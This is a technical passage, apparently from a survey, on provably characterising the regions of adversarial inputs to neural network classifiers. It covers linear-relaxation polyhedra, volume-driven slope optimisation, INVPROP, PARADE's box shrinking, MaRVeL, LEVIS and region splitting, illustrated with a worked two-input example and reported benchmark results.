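The inequalities limit x₁ to at most 1.24 and x₂ to at most 1.18, and cut off the upper right corner. A single relaxation thus locates the boundary fairly well on a network with two hidden layers of ten units.

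Both descriptions hold only inside R, because the bounds l and u do. In the running example, replacing both ReLUs with their upper lines gives

m(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − 1 = x₁ + 1.

The outer inequality is therefore x₁ ≥ −1. The point (−1.5, 3) is far outside the square. Its margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the network assigns it to t, yet it violates x₁ ≥ −1. Inner descriptions can fail in the same way. With the original class o as the target, the margin is −m(x) and its lower bound is −x₁ − 1, so the inner inequality is x₁ ≤ −1. The point (−1.5, 3) satisfies this inequality, but the network assigns it to t, not o. The description must therefore include the region's own inequalities, because the guarantee can be false without them.

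### Choosing the slopes for volume

The outer inequality x₁ ≥ −1 holds everywhere in the square, so in this case the outer description is the whole ball and tells us nothing. The inner description depends on the two lower slopes, α₁ for the unit that computes x₁ + x₂ and α₂ for the other:

α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − 1 ≥ 0.

Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a correct description, but some of the descriptions are useless.

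| Slopes (α₁, α₂) | Inner description within the square | Area | Coverage | Lowest value of the bound | Smoothed volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ ≥ ½ | 1 | 80% | −3 | 1.26 |
| (1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.5 | 40% | −3 | 1.18 |
| (½, ½) | x₁ ≥ 1, only the right edge | 0 | 0% | −2 | 1.13 |
| (0, 0) | −1 ≥ 0, empty | 0 | 0% | −1 | 1.08 |

A verifier normally tunes its slopes to maximize the bound's minimum over the region, since a positive minimum proves the property everywhere in the region. By that measure, (0, 0) is the best choice in the table because its bound reaches the margin's true minimum of −1, but the polyhedron it gives is empty. The slopes (1, 1) tie for the lowest minimum, yet they give the largest region that any single polyhedron can cover here.

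The area rule of DeepPoly and CROWN does better in this example, but a small shift in the original input makes it fail. Both units have u = |l| = 2, so CROWN's version of the rule sets both slopes to 1 and finds the strip. If the original input moves from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0), both sums range from −2.1 to 1.9, so the rule sets both slopes to 0 and the inner description is empty. However, the strip from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 0.9, with area 0.8, is still adversarial, and using slopes (1, 1) would still prove it.

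The slopes should therefore maximise the volume of the inner description. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, introduced an objective for this, and PREMAP uses it too. Computing a polytope's volume exactly is expensive, so they draw N random points x₁, …, x_N from the region and count how many satisfy all the inequalities. Let g_i(x, α) be the lower bound on the i-th margin, with K − 1 margins in all. The estimated volume is

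vol(R)/N × (the number of points x_j at which the smallest g_i(x_j, α) is at least 0).

This count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improving the slopes. Two substitutions smooth it. A sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), replaces the jump from 0 to 1, and the expression −log(e^(−g₁) + … + e^(−g_(K−1))) replaces the smallest g_i. The objective becomes

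vol(R)/N × Σ_j σ(−log Σ_i e^(−g_i(x_j, α))),

where j runs over the sampled points and i over the margins. The term for each point simplifies to 1/(1 + Σ_i e^(−g_i)). It is close to 1 when every bound is well above zero, and close to 0 when even one is well below. Gradient ascent then adjusts the slopes, and after each step any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest end. Each margin has its own set of slopes. For an outer description, the method uses the upper bounds and minimises the same expression.

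The last column of the table shows this objective for the running example, averaged over the whole square instead of a sample. The values are poor estimates of the areas, since even the empty description gets a value of 1.08. But they rank the four choices sensibly, and they differ between (½, ½) and (0, 0), where the true area is the same. Following the gradient from (½, ½) leads towards (1, 1).

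Random sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because the samples affect only the choice of slopes, and any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A bad sample can make the region smaller than necessary but cannot add a harmless input to it.

Even with the best slopes, the polyhedron may leave many adversarial inputs uncovered. Björklund and colleagues warn that the first bounds, computed for the whole input region, can be very loose. The usual remedy is to split the region and compute linear bounds for each part separately.

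### When the region is already a polyhedron

So far, R has been a box. Cutting the box down to a polyhedron and relaxing the network again inside it gives narrower ranges and tighter lines, because the region is smaller. The back-substitution is the same, but the formula for l and u no longer gives the tightest values, because a point's coordinates cannot vary independently within a polyhedron.

For the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 in the second row of the table, the box formula gives x₁ − x₂ a minimum of −2 at the corner (−1, 1), which is outside the triangle. The triangle's corners are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so x₁ − x₂ ranges only from −1 to 1 over it. The other sum, x₁ + x₂, ranges from 1 to 2, so its unit is now always on and needs no approximation.

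In two dimensions one can check the corners, but a polytope in 784 dimensions may have far too many to check. Minimising a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, so each unit needs two linear programs, one for l and one for u. Dimitrov and colleagues, whose tool PARADE cuts polyhedra out of boxes, call this potentially prohibitive for large networks. Their largest network has 62,464 neurons, so every new polyhedron would require about 125,000 linear programs. Graphics processors do not help much either. Li and colleagues point out that linear programming solvers usually run on ordinary processors, while current verifiers use graphics processors to propagate bounds for thousands of regions in parallel.

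Most of these linear programs are unnecessary. As long as each new polyhedron lies inside the original box, a neuron that is always on or always off in the box stays that way in the polyhedron. Such a neuron is already linear, so a narrower range would not improve its lines. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore use the box formula once to find the undecided neurons, which could be either on or off, and solve linear programs only for those. They report that most regions that a verifier can certify have just a few undecided neurons.

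The box formula gives both the lowest value of a bound and the corner where it occurs, and Li and colleagues test that corner as a possible counterexample. In the running example, a verifier uses the lower bound −x₁ − 1 to try to prove that o always wins. The bound reaches its minimum along the whole right edge of the square, and their rule for zero coefficients selects the corner (1, −1). The network assigns that point to t, so the failed proof has produced an adversarial example. When the selected corner is not adversarial, they use it to find which units have the most damaging gaps.

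### Enclosing all the adversarial inputs

The outer description of the running example was the whole ball because the ranges of h covered every input in the ball, including the harmless ones. An outer description only has to contain the adversarial inputs, so the ranges need not cover inputs that cannot be adversarial. Leaving those inputs out makes the upper lines tighter.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) builds on this with a method called INVPROP. For a fixed direction c, INVPROP computes a number s such that c·x ≥ s for every adversarial x in the ball. Each inequality defines a half-space that contains the whole adversarial set, and the half-spaces for several directions intersect in a polyhedron that also contains it. Using every possible direction, with the largest valid s for each, would give the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains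 all the adversarial inputs.

Finding the best s exactly is as hard as verification, but any lower bound on c·x will do. At an adversarial input all margins are at least zero, so for any multipliers γ_y ≥ 0

c·x ≥ c·x − Σ_y γ_y m_y(x).

Linear relaxation gives a linear lower bound on the right-hand side over the ball. The box formula computes the minimum of that bound, which serves as s. INVPROP uses gradient ascent on the multipliers and the slopes to increase s. INVPROP reduces to ordinary bound propagation when all multipliers are zero.

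The same inequality works with a hidden unit's sum h in place of c·x. It then limits h over the adversarial inputs alone, and this narrower range tightens the unit's upper line, which improves s and the ranges of the other units. Because the ranges in early layers now depend on later layers, INVPROP makes repeated passes through the network.

Repetition helps in the running example if we raise the constant score of o from 1 to 1.2. The first outer inequality is then x₁ ≥ −0.8, and both sums range from −1.8 to 2 over the part of the square that satisfies it, instead of from −2 to 2. New upper lines for that range give x₁ ≥ −0.66, and another round gives about −0.56. The limit is −⅓, while the true adversarial set begins at x₁ = 0.2. With the original score of 1, repetition doesn't help because the two upper lines already add up to exactly 1 at the corner (−1, 1), so no round can exclude that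 corner, and only splitting the square would help.

Kotha and colleagues designed INVPROP mainly for control systems, to find all the states from which a controller would steer into an obstacle. In one test, they used a simple moving object with two state variables and looked for the states that lead to a collision ten time steps later. With 40 directions, INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute an enclosure with 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The earlier tool ReBreach-LP, which needed a linear program solver, took 43 seconds, and its enclosure had about 4,000 times the true volume. Much of the improvement came from INVPROP's repeated rounds, which reduced the volume by about four orders of magnitude.

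Another test used a nonconvex set. An exact solver with 40 half-spaces took 1,562 seconds and gave a region 1.47 times the true volume, mostly because a convex region cannot follow a dent in the set. INVPROP took under four seconds but gave 4.39 times the true volume, and most of the difference between the two methods comes from relaxation. Splitting the input space into four parts reduced INVPROP's result to 1.14 times the true volume, with a run time of 12 seconds.

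Zhang and colleagues later compared INVPROP with PREMAP on the parking network. INVPROP's outer descriptions exceeded the true sets by 4 to 8%, and PREMAP's by 6 to 10%. Each method took about a second, while an exact method needed more than 50 minutes per lot.

For image classifiers, the usual purpose of an outer description is to show that it is empty. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on CROWN, and tested it on four classifiers of digits, with 50 images for each. The number of images verified rose from 149 to 154 out of 200. They also tried an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of the 116 cases that were not immediately easy, the verifier proved 48 without INVPROP and 54 with it. These gains are much smaller than those in the control problems, partly because α,β-CROWN was already a strong verifier, while ReBreach-LP left much room for improvement.

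The computation INVPROP needs to refine every layer also grows with the square of the network's depth. For the object detector, Kotha and colleagues applied it only to the last two intermediate layers. For networks with many inputs, they recommend using only two directions per coordinate. The outer description is then a box, which bounds each pixel's range in an adversarial picture but doesn't capture how the pixels depend on one another.

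Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, enclose the adversarial inputs differently, representing the ball as a zonotope, the set of all points c + Gβ where every entry of β lies between −1 and 1. A zonotope is like the star sets of Tran and colleagues, but its variables have fixed limits instead of a list of inequalities. At an undecided ReLU, where a star set would split in two, the method replaces the ReLU with a straight line plus an error term, which adds a new variable to β. Setting the errors to their most favourable values still turns a condition on the scores into a condition on the inputs.

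In the running example, β₁ and β₂ are simply x₁ and x₂. Each ReLU becomes h/2 + ½ plus an error between −½ and ½, so with error variables β₃ and β₄ the score of t is

β₁ + 1 + ½β₃ + ½β₄.

For t to win or tie, this must be at least 1. The errors can contribute at most 1 in total, so β₁ must be at least −1. This is the same outer inequality as before, because the line plus its largest error is the upper line h/2 + 1.

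Koller and colleagues use a two-input example in which the method does better. The unit that decides whether an output is unsafe is on for the whole input square, so it has no error term. The condition becomes β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, which is exact and discards seven eighths of the square in one step. In general, the errors leave some harmless inputs in the enclosure. The method then propagates this smaller set through the network again, with narrower ranges and smaller errors, and repeats. In one of their illustrations, nothing unsafe is left after the fourth round, which proves the network safe.

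The purpose is again to speed up verification. Verifiers usually split a difficult problem into many subproblems, and removing inputs already known to be safe reduces how many they need. The procedure uses only matrix operations, so it runs on graphics processors without a linear program solver. On benchmarks from the 2024 verification contest, Koller and colleagues found their tool competitive with the top-ranking entries.

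## Shrinking a box until it is proved, then widening it

On a deep network, the linear bounds for the whole ball can be so loose that the inner polyhedron is empty even though adversarial inputs exist. PARADE, which Dimitrov and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022, therefore starts with a smaller region, a box around the adversarial inputs found by many attacks. It shrinks the box until a verifier proves that every input in it is adversarial. An optional last step widens the proved box into a polyhedron.

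### A box around the attacks

For changes to pixel values, Dimitrov and colleagues ran two gradient-based attacks on each picture and collected 2,500 adversarial examples from each, all for the same target class. The starting box O is the smallest box that contains these examples.

*Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) calls O an overapproximation but notes that the attacks may miss part of the adversarial set. O can then leave that part out, so it is not strictly an outer description. O usually contains harmless inputs too. Neither problem affects the final guarantee, because the verifier checks the finished region without relying on the attacks. In the running example, thorough attacks would give a box close to O = [0, 1] × [−1, 1], the right half of the square, including the notch.

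PARADE runs the verifier once per round and treats the resulting linear bound as fixed while it chooses the next box. Optimising the limits of the box directly, by following the gradient of its volume while keeping the verifier's bound positive, would need a full run of the verifier at every step. The steps would also have to be tiny, because a small change in the limits can change the bound a great deal. A bad starting box also tends to lead to a small region.

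### One round of shrinking

The verifier returns a linear lower bound on each margin, and PARADE keeps the bound L(x) = a·x + b with the lowest minimum, e, over the box. If e ≥ 0, the proof is complete. Otherwise the minimum falls short of zero by −e, and the box has to shrink.

If coordinate j runs from l_j to u_j, the box formula becomes

min L = Σ_j max(a_j, 0)·l_j + Σ_j min(a_j, 0)·u_j + b.

The coefficients a_j are fixed numbers, so this expression is linear in the limits of the box. PARADE can therefore find the next box with a linear program:

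maximise Σ_j (u_j − l_j) subject to min L ≥ −p,

where the new limits must also lie within the old ones. The number p is the shortfall that the next box may still have. PARADE sets p = −c·e for a chosen c between 0 and 1, so c = 0.5 halves the shortfall as measured by the current L.

In the running example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −1 to 2 over O. The area rule sets both lower slopes to 1, which gives L(x) = 2x₁ − 1 and e = −1. Only the lower limit of x₁ affects the minimum of L, because x₁ has a positive coefficient and x₂ has coefficient zero. With c = 0.5, the first linear program requires 2l₁ − 1 ≥ −0.5, so l₁ moves to 0.25. The coordinate x₂ keeps its full range, since cutting it would lose width without raising the bound. L stays the same in every later round.

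| Round | Lower limit of x₁ | Lowest bound e | Allowed shortfall p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.125 | 0.0625, replaced by 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | none needed |

PARADE sets p to zero once p is at or below a stopping threshold, here 0.1. This happens in round 4, and without it the shortfall would keep halving forever. With p at zero, the next linear program requires the current bound to be nonnegative on the box. The final box U is the familiar strip x₁ ≥ ½.

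A simpler scheme, uniform shrinking, moves every limit inwards by the same amount δ and finds the smallest sufficient δ by binary search. In the example this gives the box [δ, 1 − δ] × [−1 + δ, 1 − δ]. The box contains the harmless point (δ, 0) for every δ below ½, and at δ = ½ it collapses to a line segment. Uniform shrinking narrows x₂ as much as x₁, although narrowing x₂ does not help the proof.

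### Total width instead of volume

The linear program maximises the sum of the widths rather than their product, the volume, which makes the problem easy to solve but affects the shape of the box. To raise the minimum of L by one unit, a limit of coordinate j must move by 1/|a_j|. The program therefore loses the least width by cutting the coordinate with the largest |a_j|, and it reduces that coordinate to a single value before it cuts the next one. Dimitrov and colleagues report this pattern in their results, where a few pixels can take only one value and most keep a wide range.

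A box with even one such pixel has zero volume. It may still contain an enormous number of pictures, because stored pixel values are discrete. The sizes reported for PARADE are counts of pictures.

Maximizing the sum of the widths can produce a box with no area, as a linear classifier on the square [0, 1]² shows. Let the margin be x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the adversarial set is a triangle of area ½. The bound is exact here, and a proved box must satisfy l₁ + l₂ ≥ 1. The box [½, 1] × [½, 1] has total width 1 and area ¼. The segment with x₁ = 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1 has no area, but its total width is also 1, so the linear program scores it the same as the box.

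Maximising the logarithm of the volume would favour the box, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as any width approaches zero. PARADE uses this objective for rotations, shifts and similar changes, where a region has only three or four parameters. The problem is then no longer a linear program, so PARADE runs a gradient search from many starting points and keeps the best result.

### Why the box shrinks gradually

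With p = 0 in the first round, PARADE would need only one linear program. It would find the same strip in the running example, because L never changes there. But in general L improves as the box shrinks, and an early L can exclude inputs that a later one would prove adversarial.

For example, if a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin ½ − ReLU(x), the adversarial set is x ≤ ½. Replacing the ReLU with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, gives the lower bound L(x) = −x/2 on the margin, and the minimum of L is −½ at x = 1. Setting p = 0 requires the box's upper limit u to satisfy −u/2 ≥ 0, so the box shrinks to [−1, 0] and excludes every adversarial input between 0 and ½.

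With c = 0.5, the allowed shortfall is ¼ and the upper limit moves only to ½. On the new box [−1, ½], the upper line is (x + 1)/3 and the bound is ½ − (x + 1)/3. The bound's minimum is zero, at x = ½, so the verifier's second run proves the entire adversarial set.

Dimitrov and colleagues measured the effect of c using a digit classifier with 48,064 neurons and scaled and shifted pictures. The attack had succeeded in 46 cases. With c = 0.45, PARADE proved 25 regions, averaging 1.6 rounds and 264 seconds. With c = 0.65, it proved 42, averaging 4.5 rounds and 441 seconds. With c = 0.85, it proved 44, averaging 10.6 rounds and 871 seconds.

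The guaranteed median number of pictures in a region rose from 10⁵⁹ to 10⁶⁴ and then to 10¹¹³ over the same three settings. At c = 0.55 it was 10⁵², but the medians are hard to compare because a larger c also adds regions that were not proved at a smaller c. For this experiment, Dimitrov and colleagues chose 0.65 as a compromise between speed and the number of regions proved.

### What the loop guarantees

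PARADE returns a box only after the verifier has found a nonnegative bound for every margin on that box. Every point in a returned box is therefore adversarial, whatever happened in earlier rounds. However, the loop may never reach such a box.

Let U_i be the box after i rounds of shrinking, L_i the linear bound that the verifier computes for it, and e_i the minimum of L_i over U_i. Dimitrov and colleagues prove convergence under an assumption they call objective monotonicity. If a region X lies inside a region Y, the bound computed for X must have at least as high a minimum over X as the bound computed for Y has over X. Since U_i lies inside U_(i−1),

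e_i = min over U_i of L_i ≥ min over U_i of L_(i−1) ≥ −p_(i−1) = c·e_(i−1).

Applying the inequality repeatedly gives e_i ≥ cⁱ·e₀, so the shortfall shrinks at least geometrically. Once the allowed shortfall falls to the threshold, PARADE sets p to zero, and the same inequality gives e_i ≥ 0 in the next round.

DeepPoly, the verifier that PARADE uses for pixel changes, does not always meet the assumption. Suppose the margin is a single ReLU(x) and x ranges from −2 to 1. The area rule sets the slope of the lower bound to 0, so the bound is 0 everywhere. If the range shrinks to [−0.9, 1], the rule sets the slope to 1 and the bound becomes x, with a minimum of −0.9. The smaller region has a worse bound, although the true minimum of the margin is 0 on both. Dimitrov and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in practice. When they occur, PARADE may need more rounds, or reach its limit on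 rounds and return nothing, but it cannot return a wrong region.

For pixel changes, Dimitrov and colleagues start with c = 0.99 and multiply c by 0.99 in each round. The first cuts are therefore very small relative to the shortfall, and later ones are larger. This schedule guarantees a thousandfold reduction of the shortfall in 37 rounds, compared with 688 if c stayed at 0.99.

### Widening the box into a polyhedron

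The proved box U can be much smaller than the adversarial set around it because its sides must be parallel to the axes. PARADE's optional last step looks for a polyhedron P that contains U and lies inside O. It starts again from O and adds half-space constraints in rounds until the verifier proves the remaining region.

Some of these constraints come from the margins. If the lower bound L_y for the margin over class y is not positive throughout the current polyhedron, PARADE starts from the cut L_y(x) ≥ 0. Adding this cut for every such class would give a provably adversarial region at once, but the cuts might remove part of U, because these bounds are computed over a larger region than U and are usually looser than the ones that proved U. PARADE therefore shifts each cut outwards until it removes none of U.

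For any half-space h(x) ≥ 0, let h_min be the minimum of h over U, which the formula for boxes gives directly. PARADE replaces h with

h̃(x) = h(x) − min(0, h_min).

The inclusions U ⊆ P ⊆ O follow from this definition. The construction starts from O and only adds constraints, so P lies inside O. To show that P contains U, note that every point x in U satisfies h(x) ≥ h_min. If h_min is nonnegative, h̃(x) = h(x) ≥ 0. If h_min is negative, h̃(x) = h(x) − h_min ≥ 0. Every shifted half-space therefore contains U, and so does their intersection.

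In the linear example with margin x₁ + x₂ − 1, suppose the shrinking loop ends with U = [½, 1] × [½, 1]. The minimum of the margin over U is zero, so the cut x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 needs no shift. P is then the whole triangle, which has twice the area of U. P would be the same if the loop ended with the segment of zero area.

After a shift, the margin cuts alone no longer guarantee that the region is adversarial, so the verifier has to run again on the smaller polyhedron. Dimitrov and colleagues found that using only margin cuts works well for the first few rounds but then makes almost no progress. The new cuts closely resemble the previous ones, and they suspect this is because the region has changed too little to affect the relaxation. If a cut leaves the range of every undecided neuron unchanged, the verifier returns the same bound, PARADE shifts it by the same amount, and the next round repeats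 the previous one. With ten digits there are at most nine margin cuts per round, while shrinking a box can move many of its 1,568 limits at once.

PARADE therefore adds two more cuts for every undecided neuron. Let L_h(x) and U_h(x) be the verifier's linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's sum. The constraint L_h(x) ≥ 0 would make the neuron always on, and −U_h(x) ≥ 0 would make it always off. These constraints generally contradict each other, but shifting both to contain U removes the conflict.

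In the running example, where U is the strip x₁ ≥ ½, the sum x₁ + x₂ ranges from −½ to 2 over U. The two shifted cuts for that neuron are x₁ + x₂ ≥ −½ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, so they limit the sum on P to exactly its range on U. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the linear bounds are inexact and the match is looser, but the cuts still bring the neuron's range on P closer to its range on U, where the verifier has already succeeded. The polyhedral step cannot enlarge the strip, since no convex region in this example improves on it.

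This step makes the description longer and the search slower. Each round can add two constraints per undecided neuron, and computing the neuron ranges requires linear programs instead of the box formula. Dimitrov and colleagues prove that P contains U, but not that this step always finishes. Like the first loop, it fails if it has not finished within a fixed number of rounds.

### Results on five networks

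Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. All the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights across the whole picture, except for one fully connected digit network. The tests used the first 100 test pictures from each collection, excluding any that the network misclassified. Each case pairs a picture with a target class for which the attack succeeded.

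Each cell below gives the number of proved regions, their median size in pictures and the average time per case. A region counts as a success only if it contains more than 1,000 pictures. For the polyhedron, the size is an upper limit because it is the number of pictures in a box drawn around the polyhedron.

| Network | Neurons | Cases | Uniform shrinking | PARADE box | PARADE polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
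| Digits, fully connected | 1,610 | 53 | 41; 10²⁴; 272 s | 53; 10¹²¹; 114 s | 53; < 10¹⁹¹; 1,556 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | 3,604 | 32 | 31; 10³³⁹; 171 s | 32; 10⁴⁹⁴; 74 s | 32; < 10⁵⁶¹; 141 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | 48,064 | 29 | 15; 10⁹; 1,933 s | 28; 10¹³⁷; 880 s | 28; < 10¹⁷³; 5,636 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 44 | 28; 10³⁶⁰; 238 s | 44; 10⁴⁸⁶; 113 s | 44; < 10⁵⁴³; 264 s |
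| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 36 | 26; 10³⁸⁰; 479 s | 36; 10⁵⁷³; 404 s | 36; < 10⁶⁵⁴; 610 s |

PARADE's box succeeded in 193 of 194 cases, and uniform shrinking succeeded in 141. In the one case where PARADE failed, the starting box O itself contained fewer than 1,000 pictures. PARADE was also faster on every network. The paper's introduction gives a time of about two minutes for the regions of 10⁵⁷³ pictures, but its results and Dimitrov's later summary give 404 seconds, which is nearly seven minutes.

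The gain from the polyhedral step is harder to determine. A polyhedron contains the proved box, so the box's size is a lower limit on the polyhedron's size. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the median polyhedron size lies somewhere between 10⁵⁷³ and 10⁶⁵⁴, and it could be close to either end.

Depending on the network, a polyhedron took on average 1.5 to 14 times as long as a box. The ratio was highest for the smallest network and lowest for the largest, probably because the time depends on the number of undecided neurons rather than the total number. The large CIFAR-10 network was also the only one trained to resist attacks, which may have left it with fewer undecided neurons.

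The shrinking loop at first failed to converge for two of the digit networks, the fully connected one and the large convolutional one. The lowest bound on O was below −1,000, and Dimitrov and colleagues suspect that errors had accumulated over the many wide layers. They used uniform shrinking to bring the shortfall below 100, then started the normal loop from the smaller box. This probably helps because the coefficients of such a loose bound are a poor guide to which pixels matter, so the linear program cuts the wrong ones, whereas uniform shrinking does not use the coefficients.

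Dimitrov and colleagues say their largest network was among the largest that verifiers could then handle with reasonable speed and precision. PARADE needs a verifier that can prove the final region, so at the time it could not be used on networks for full-size photographs such as those in ImageNet.

### An earlier way to optimise a box

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, had already optimised boxes with a different width for each pixel. Their aim was the opposite of PARADE's: to find the largest box around a correctly classified picture that contains no adversarial examples. The box allows pixel j to change by up to ε_j in either direction, and the method maximises

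Σ_j log ε_j

on the condition that the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score by a small constant. At each step, the method recomputes these bounds and differentiates them with respect to all the ε_j. It adds a penalty for breaking the condition, so the result may still break it slightly. At the end it multiplies every ε_j by 0.99 until the condition holds.

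For a digit classifier with three layers of 300 units, the geometric mean of the ε_j was 0.0350, compared with 0.0309 when all pixels had to share one value. Over 784 pixels, this 13% difference multiplies the volume by about 10⁴². For a network of the same shape trained on adversarial examples, the means were 0.1404 and 0.0507 respectively. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher conclude that such networks ignore more of the pixels, so the box can extend further in those directions.

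Dimitrov and colleagues adapted this method to find adversarial boxes and compared it with PARADE on another fully connected digit classifier. Both methods started from the same O and took about 200 seconds. PARADE proved all 84 regions, with a median size of 10¹⁸⁴ pictures. The adapted method proved 76, with a median of 10⁴⁶.

The two methods differ in several ways, and a test on one network cannot separate the effects of these differences. The logarithm is probably one cause of the difference in results. An ε_j of zero would make the sum minus infinity, so the older method cannot fix a few sensitive pixels to give the others more room. PARADE's linear program does this. The older method also bounds each score separately, which weakens its proofs.

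### Growing a region with exact verification

Two more recent methods replace the linear bounds with exact optimisation. Both look for regions without adversarial examples, but the same mathematics applies if the starting point is an adversarial example and the target class t replaces the correct class.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, grow a box outwards from a single input. Their tool, MaRVeL, describes a ReLU with sum h and output z by four inequalities and a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

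z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·s, z ≤ h − l(1 − s),

where l and u are the limits of h as before. If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give z = h. If s = 0, the first and third give z = 0. Finding the lowest margin in a box is then a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The solver returns the lowest margin and the input where it occurs. MaRVeL computes the gradient of the margin at that input and uses it to expand the box in directions that keep the margin high. If a step lets in an input from the wrong class, MaRVeL returns to the last proved box and freezes the limits that let the input in. It normally stops when no limit can move further.

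In tests with two inputs, the average width of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the best possible. Two earlier methods based on linear relaxation reached at most 26%. On pictures and other larger inputs, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of the earlier methods, but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that no side of the final box can move outwards without letting in a wrong input, provided verification is exact, the steps are small and MaRVeL freezes as few limits as possible. Their practical version freezes more limits to save time and encodes only some of the neurons exactly. Its boxes are still proved, but they may not be maximal.

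Unlike PARADE, MaRVeL must keep its starting input in the box, which can severely restrict the box. In the running example, (0.2, 0.9) is adversarial. Any adversarial box that contains it must have a lower left corner (l₁, l₂) with l₁ ≤ 0.2 and l₁ + l₂ ≥ 1, so its area is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. PARADE can drop this point, and it finds the strip, which has area 1. But someone who wants to know how far one particular adversarial example can vary needs a region that contains it.

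*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves the centre of the region as it grows. For a given centre, it uses mixed-integer programming to find the nearest input that breaks the required condition. The distance to that input is the radius of the largest valid ball around that centre. It then searches for boundary points in several pairs of opposite directions, takes their average as the new centre and repeats until the radius stops changing. The final ball touches the boundary in at least two places. For a three-input network that models electricity flow in a small power grid, the final radii were 3 to 9 times those of simpler methods that kept the centre fixed.

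An L-infinity ball has the same width in every coordinate, so unlike PARADE's boxes, it cannot adapt to the shape of the set. The largest such ball inside the adversarial set of the running example is a square with side ½, which covers 0.25, a quarter of the strip's area.

For image classifiers, Chehade and colleagues use a faster solver that assigns integer variables only to neurons whose on/off state it cannot determine otherwise. On networks with 894 neurons, each search took 1.34 seconds for digits and 5.96 for CIFAR-10, compared with 10.48 and 17.47 seconds for a standard mixed-integer program. But the faster solver is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only when the pattern of active neurons meets certain requirements. If it returns a more distant violation, the radius is too large and the ball may contain inputs that break the condition. The measured errors were small, at most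 0.004, but a region that must be adversarial throughout would still need a final check by a verifier.

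## Covering more of the set with several polyhedra

No single polyhedron can cover more than 80% of the adversarial set in the running example. To cover more, one can split the ball into parts, compute linear bounds on each part separately, and keep all the resulting polyhedra. Verifiers split regions in the same way to determine whether any mistake exists, a method called branch and bound. Björklund and colleagues call the variant for describing a set branch and refine. It keeps splitting until the polyhedra contain a share of the set's volume that the user chooses in advance.

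### Two cuts in the running example

One ReLU unit switches along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, it outputs exactly x₁ + x₂ and needs no approximation. The other unit can still be active or inactive there, and a lower slope of 1 again gives the bound 2x₁ − 1 on the margin. The polyhedron for this part is the strip x₁ ≥ ½ without the corner where x₁ + x₂ < 0, and its area is 0.875.

Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the same unit outputs 0, so the lower bound on the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 1. The inequalities x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 give a triangle of area 0.25. Together, the two polyhedra cover 1.125 of the set's area of 1.25, or 90%.

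The triangle already contains every adversarial input on its side of the cut, so further cuts can improve the description only on the other side. Cutting that side along x₁ = x₂ fixes the state of the remaining unit and gives the trapezoid and the upper triangle of the exact description.

The outer description shrinks too. Before any cut, it is the whole square. After the cut along x₁ + x₂ = 0, the upper line of the undecided unit limits it to 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 on one side, leaving an area of 1.67, and to x₁ ≥ x₂ on the other, leaving an area of 1. Cutting both sides along x₁ = x₂ makes the outer description exact.

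| Units decided | Inner area | Coverage | Outer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.125 | 90% | 2.67 |
| Both | 1.25 | 100% | 1.25 |

One could also cut on an input coordinate. Halving the square at x₁ = 0 or at x₂ = 0 leaves the inner coverage at 80%, because neither cut separates the strip from the pieces it misses. Full coverage requires three such cuts: at x₁ = 0, then at x₁ = ½ in the right half, then at x₂ = 0 in the piece between those two cuts.

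### How PREMAP chooses its cuts

PREMAP keeps a list of parts, each with its polyhedron, and always cuts the part where the most volume is missing. As when it chooses slopes, it estimates the volume from N random points, here with

vol(part)/N × (points with the target class − points in the polyhedron).

After the cut along x₁ + x₂ = 0 in the running example, this is about 0.125 for one part and 0 for the other, so PREMAP would cut only the first part. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches the target or the number of cuts reaches a limit. If it stops early, the inner description is still valid but covers less of the set.

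Zhang and colleagues prove that a cut never reduces the total volume, because each smaller part has narrower ranges and therefore tighter lines. This holds only if the lower slopes do not get worse, as they can under DeepPoly's area rule. A tool can prevent such losses by keeping the old inequalities, which remain valid on both halves.

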